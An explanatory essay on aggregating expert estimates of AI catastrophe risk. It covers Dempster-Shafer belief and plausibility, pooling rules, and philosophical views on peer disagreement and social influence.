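An expert who gives a 20 per cent probability of catastrophe may have a great deal of evidence or may be mostly guessing. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes that policymakers also ask experts how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not.

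Lohn explains the idea with a die. You have seen three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. A reasonable estimate of the probability of rolling a star is one in three, since one of the three sides you have seen has a star. But you know of only one star among the six sides, so the "Belief" in a star is one in six. Only two sides are certainly blank, so the "Plausibility" of a star is four in six. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures your ignorance, and it shrinks as you see more sides.

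An expert divides 100 per cent among certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N) and ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and Lohn derives the probability C / (C + N) from them. Lohn applies this method to the 2023 debate's starting medians of 25 and 0.1 per cent.

| | Certain it will happen | Certain it will not | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
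| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% |
| Sceptical | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% |

In this invented case, the two sides' probabilities differ by a factor of 250, but they have exactly the same Belief in catastrophe and disagree only about how much evidence there is against it. Lohn does not think the participants meant this. Their arguments suggest that the concerned group had more evidence for catastrophe in mind and the sceptics more evidence against it. But nobody asked them, and the probabilities alone are not enough to tell.

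Combining these answers is harder than collecting them. Suppose two experts assign 15 and 20 per cent to catastrophe. If they assign the rest to "don't know", the standard rule (Dempster's) gives a combined Belief in catastrophe of 32 per cent. If they assign the rest to "no catastrophe", the same rule gives 4.2 per cent. Lohn acknowledges that there are several rules, that they can give different results and that some produce paradoxes.

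Dempster's rule also assumes that the experts are independent. Ten experts who each have a Belief of 15 per cent, and are otherwise ignorant, would reach a combined Belief of

1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80, or 80 per cent.

If all ten experts had read the same paper, the right answer would still be 15. When experts have assessed the same evidence, Lohn recommends a version of geometric pooling, which keeps the result close to their individual answers. Someone still has to judge how independent the experts are. An expert protecting an identity could also exaggerate the strength of the evidence as easily as the probability, but the extra questions would at least make it harder to present a guess as a finding.

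### What one expert's agreement adds

Philosophers have approached the same problem by asking what a reasonable person should do when experts disagree. Alvin Goldman considered a novice choosing between two experts whose arguments the novice cannot follow. The novice can look at how well each expert answers the other, what other experts think, whether either has a stake in the matter, and their track records. Goldman argued against simply counting each expert's supporters, because a follower who would repeat a guru's opinion whether or not it was true adds no evidence for it.

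A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a student's agreement supports a famous supervisor's claim. It is the probability that the student agrees if the supervisor is right, divided by the probability that the student agrees if the supervisor is wrong. If the student agrees 95 per cent of the time in both cases, the ratio is 1 and a novice should ignore the student. If the student agrees 90 per cent of the time when the supervisor is right and 60 per cent when the supervisor is wrong, the ratio is 1.5. A novice who gave the claim a 20 per cent chance before hearing this student agree should then raise it to about 27 per cent.

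Jennifer Lackey has argued that people's agreement can be some evidence even when they depend on the same source, provided they assess it critically, notice when it is unreliable and take responsibility for what they conclude. This fits AI safety fairly well. Many researchers first met the argument for catastrophe in the same few books, but some have since run experiments that could have gone against it. In judging how much such a researcher's agreement adds, it helps to know what would have made them disagree and whether anyone in their position ever has.

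Experts who disagree with each other face a similar problem. Elkin and Pettigrew recall a well-known example in which two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 a person while the other gets $45. Adam Elga holds that if you thought beforehand that your friend was as likely as you to be right, you should give both answers equal weight. Thomas Kelly replies that the original evidence still counts, so a friend who calculated correctly has better reason to stay confident than one who made a mistake.

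The equal-weight view does not specify whether the AI camps should compromise on 10 per cent or 1.7 per cent. It also applies only to people who regard each other as equals. Elga observed that opponents in disputes such as the one over abortion also disagree about many related questions, so each already thinks the other has poor judgement on the subject and need not defer. The same reasoning would apply to AI researchers whose beliefs cluster. Someone who thinks an opponent is wrong about scaling, the date of AGI and off switches has three reasons not to defer to that opponent on extinction, or only one if a single mistaken premise lies behind all three disagreements.

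Kelly's view lets people who have judged the evidence well keep their opinion, which seems right when somebody has found a real flaw in an argument. But both camps believe they have judged it well, and identity-protective cognition would make that belief unreliable. They can ask a third person to settle a checkable matter, such as whether an experiment had a proper control, but nobody knows the correct probability of extinction.

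### When a group's influence explains a belief

If social influence discredits a belief about AI risk, it discredits the beliefs of both worried and sceptical researchers, unless someone shows that one side is under more of it. People on each side sometimes dismiss the other side's view as a product of such influence. They say that worried researchers fear AI because their friends and funders do, or that sceptics dismiss the danger because they work in departments or companies where fear looks foolish. Either explanation may be partly true.

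The argument also does not show whether experts' estimates of the risk are too high or too low. Suppose you would put the risk at 5 per cent without expert advice. A worried researcher then issues a warning, which you think is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, so you raise your estimate to about 14 per cent. If you later learn that the researcher would have issued the warning whatever the evidence, you should return to 5 per cent but go no lower, because an uninformative warning is not evidence of safety. Likewise, if a sceptic's reassurance had lowered your estimate to 1.7 per cent and you learn that it was uninformative, you should go back up to 5 per cent.

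Joshi's advice to be less confident in a bundle of beliefs is similarly incomplete when the belief is a small probability. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12 per cent and becomes less confident that AI is safe must raise that estimate. But for a worried researcher at 20 per cent, becoming less confident could mean moving down towards the sceptics or up towards 50 per cent.

A reader who can follow the arguments for a belief should assess their premises and ignore who holds it, because the belief's origin does not refute the arguments. The origin matters more for claims the reader has to take on trust, such as the result of an unpublished experiment or a specialist's sense of how fast the field is moving.

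Judging arguments on their merits has a weakness too, because people find more arguments for whichever conclusion they set out to support. If a hundred paid researchers search for ways AI could escape control and five search for reasons it could not, the published case for danger will be longer and better developed even if the truth lies in the middle. In a large company with products to sell, the case for safety could be the better developed one. Someone weighing the two cases should therefore ask how hard people have looked for arguments on each side. A funder could help by paying capable people on each side to make the best case against their own view.
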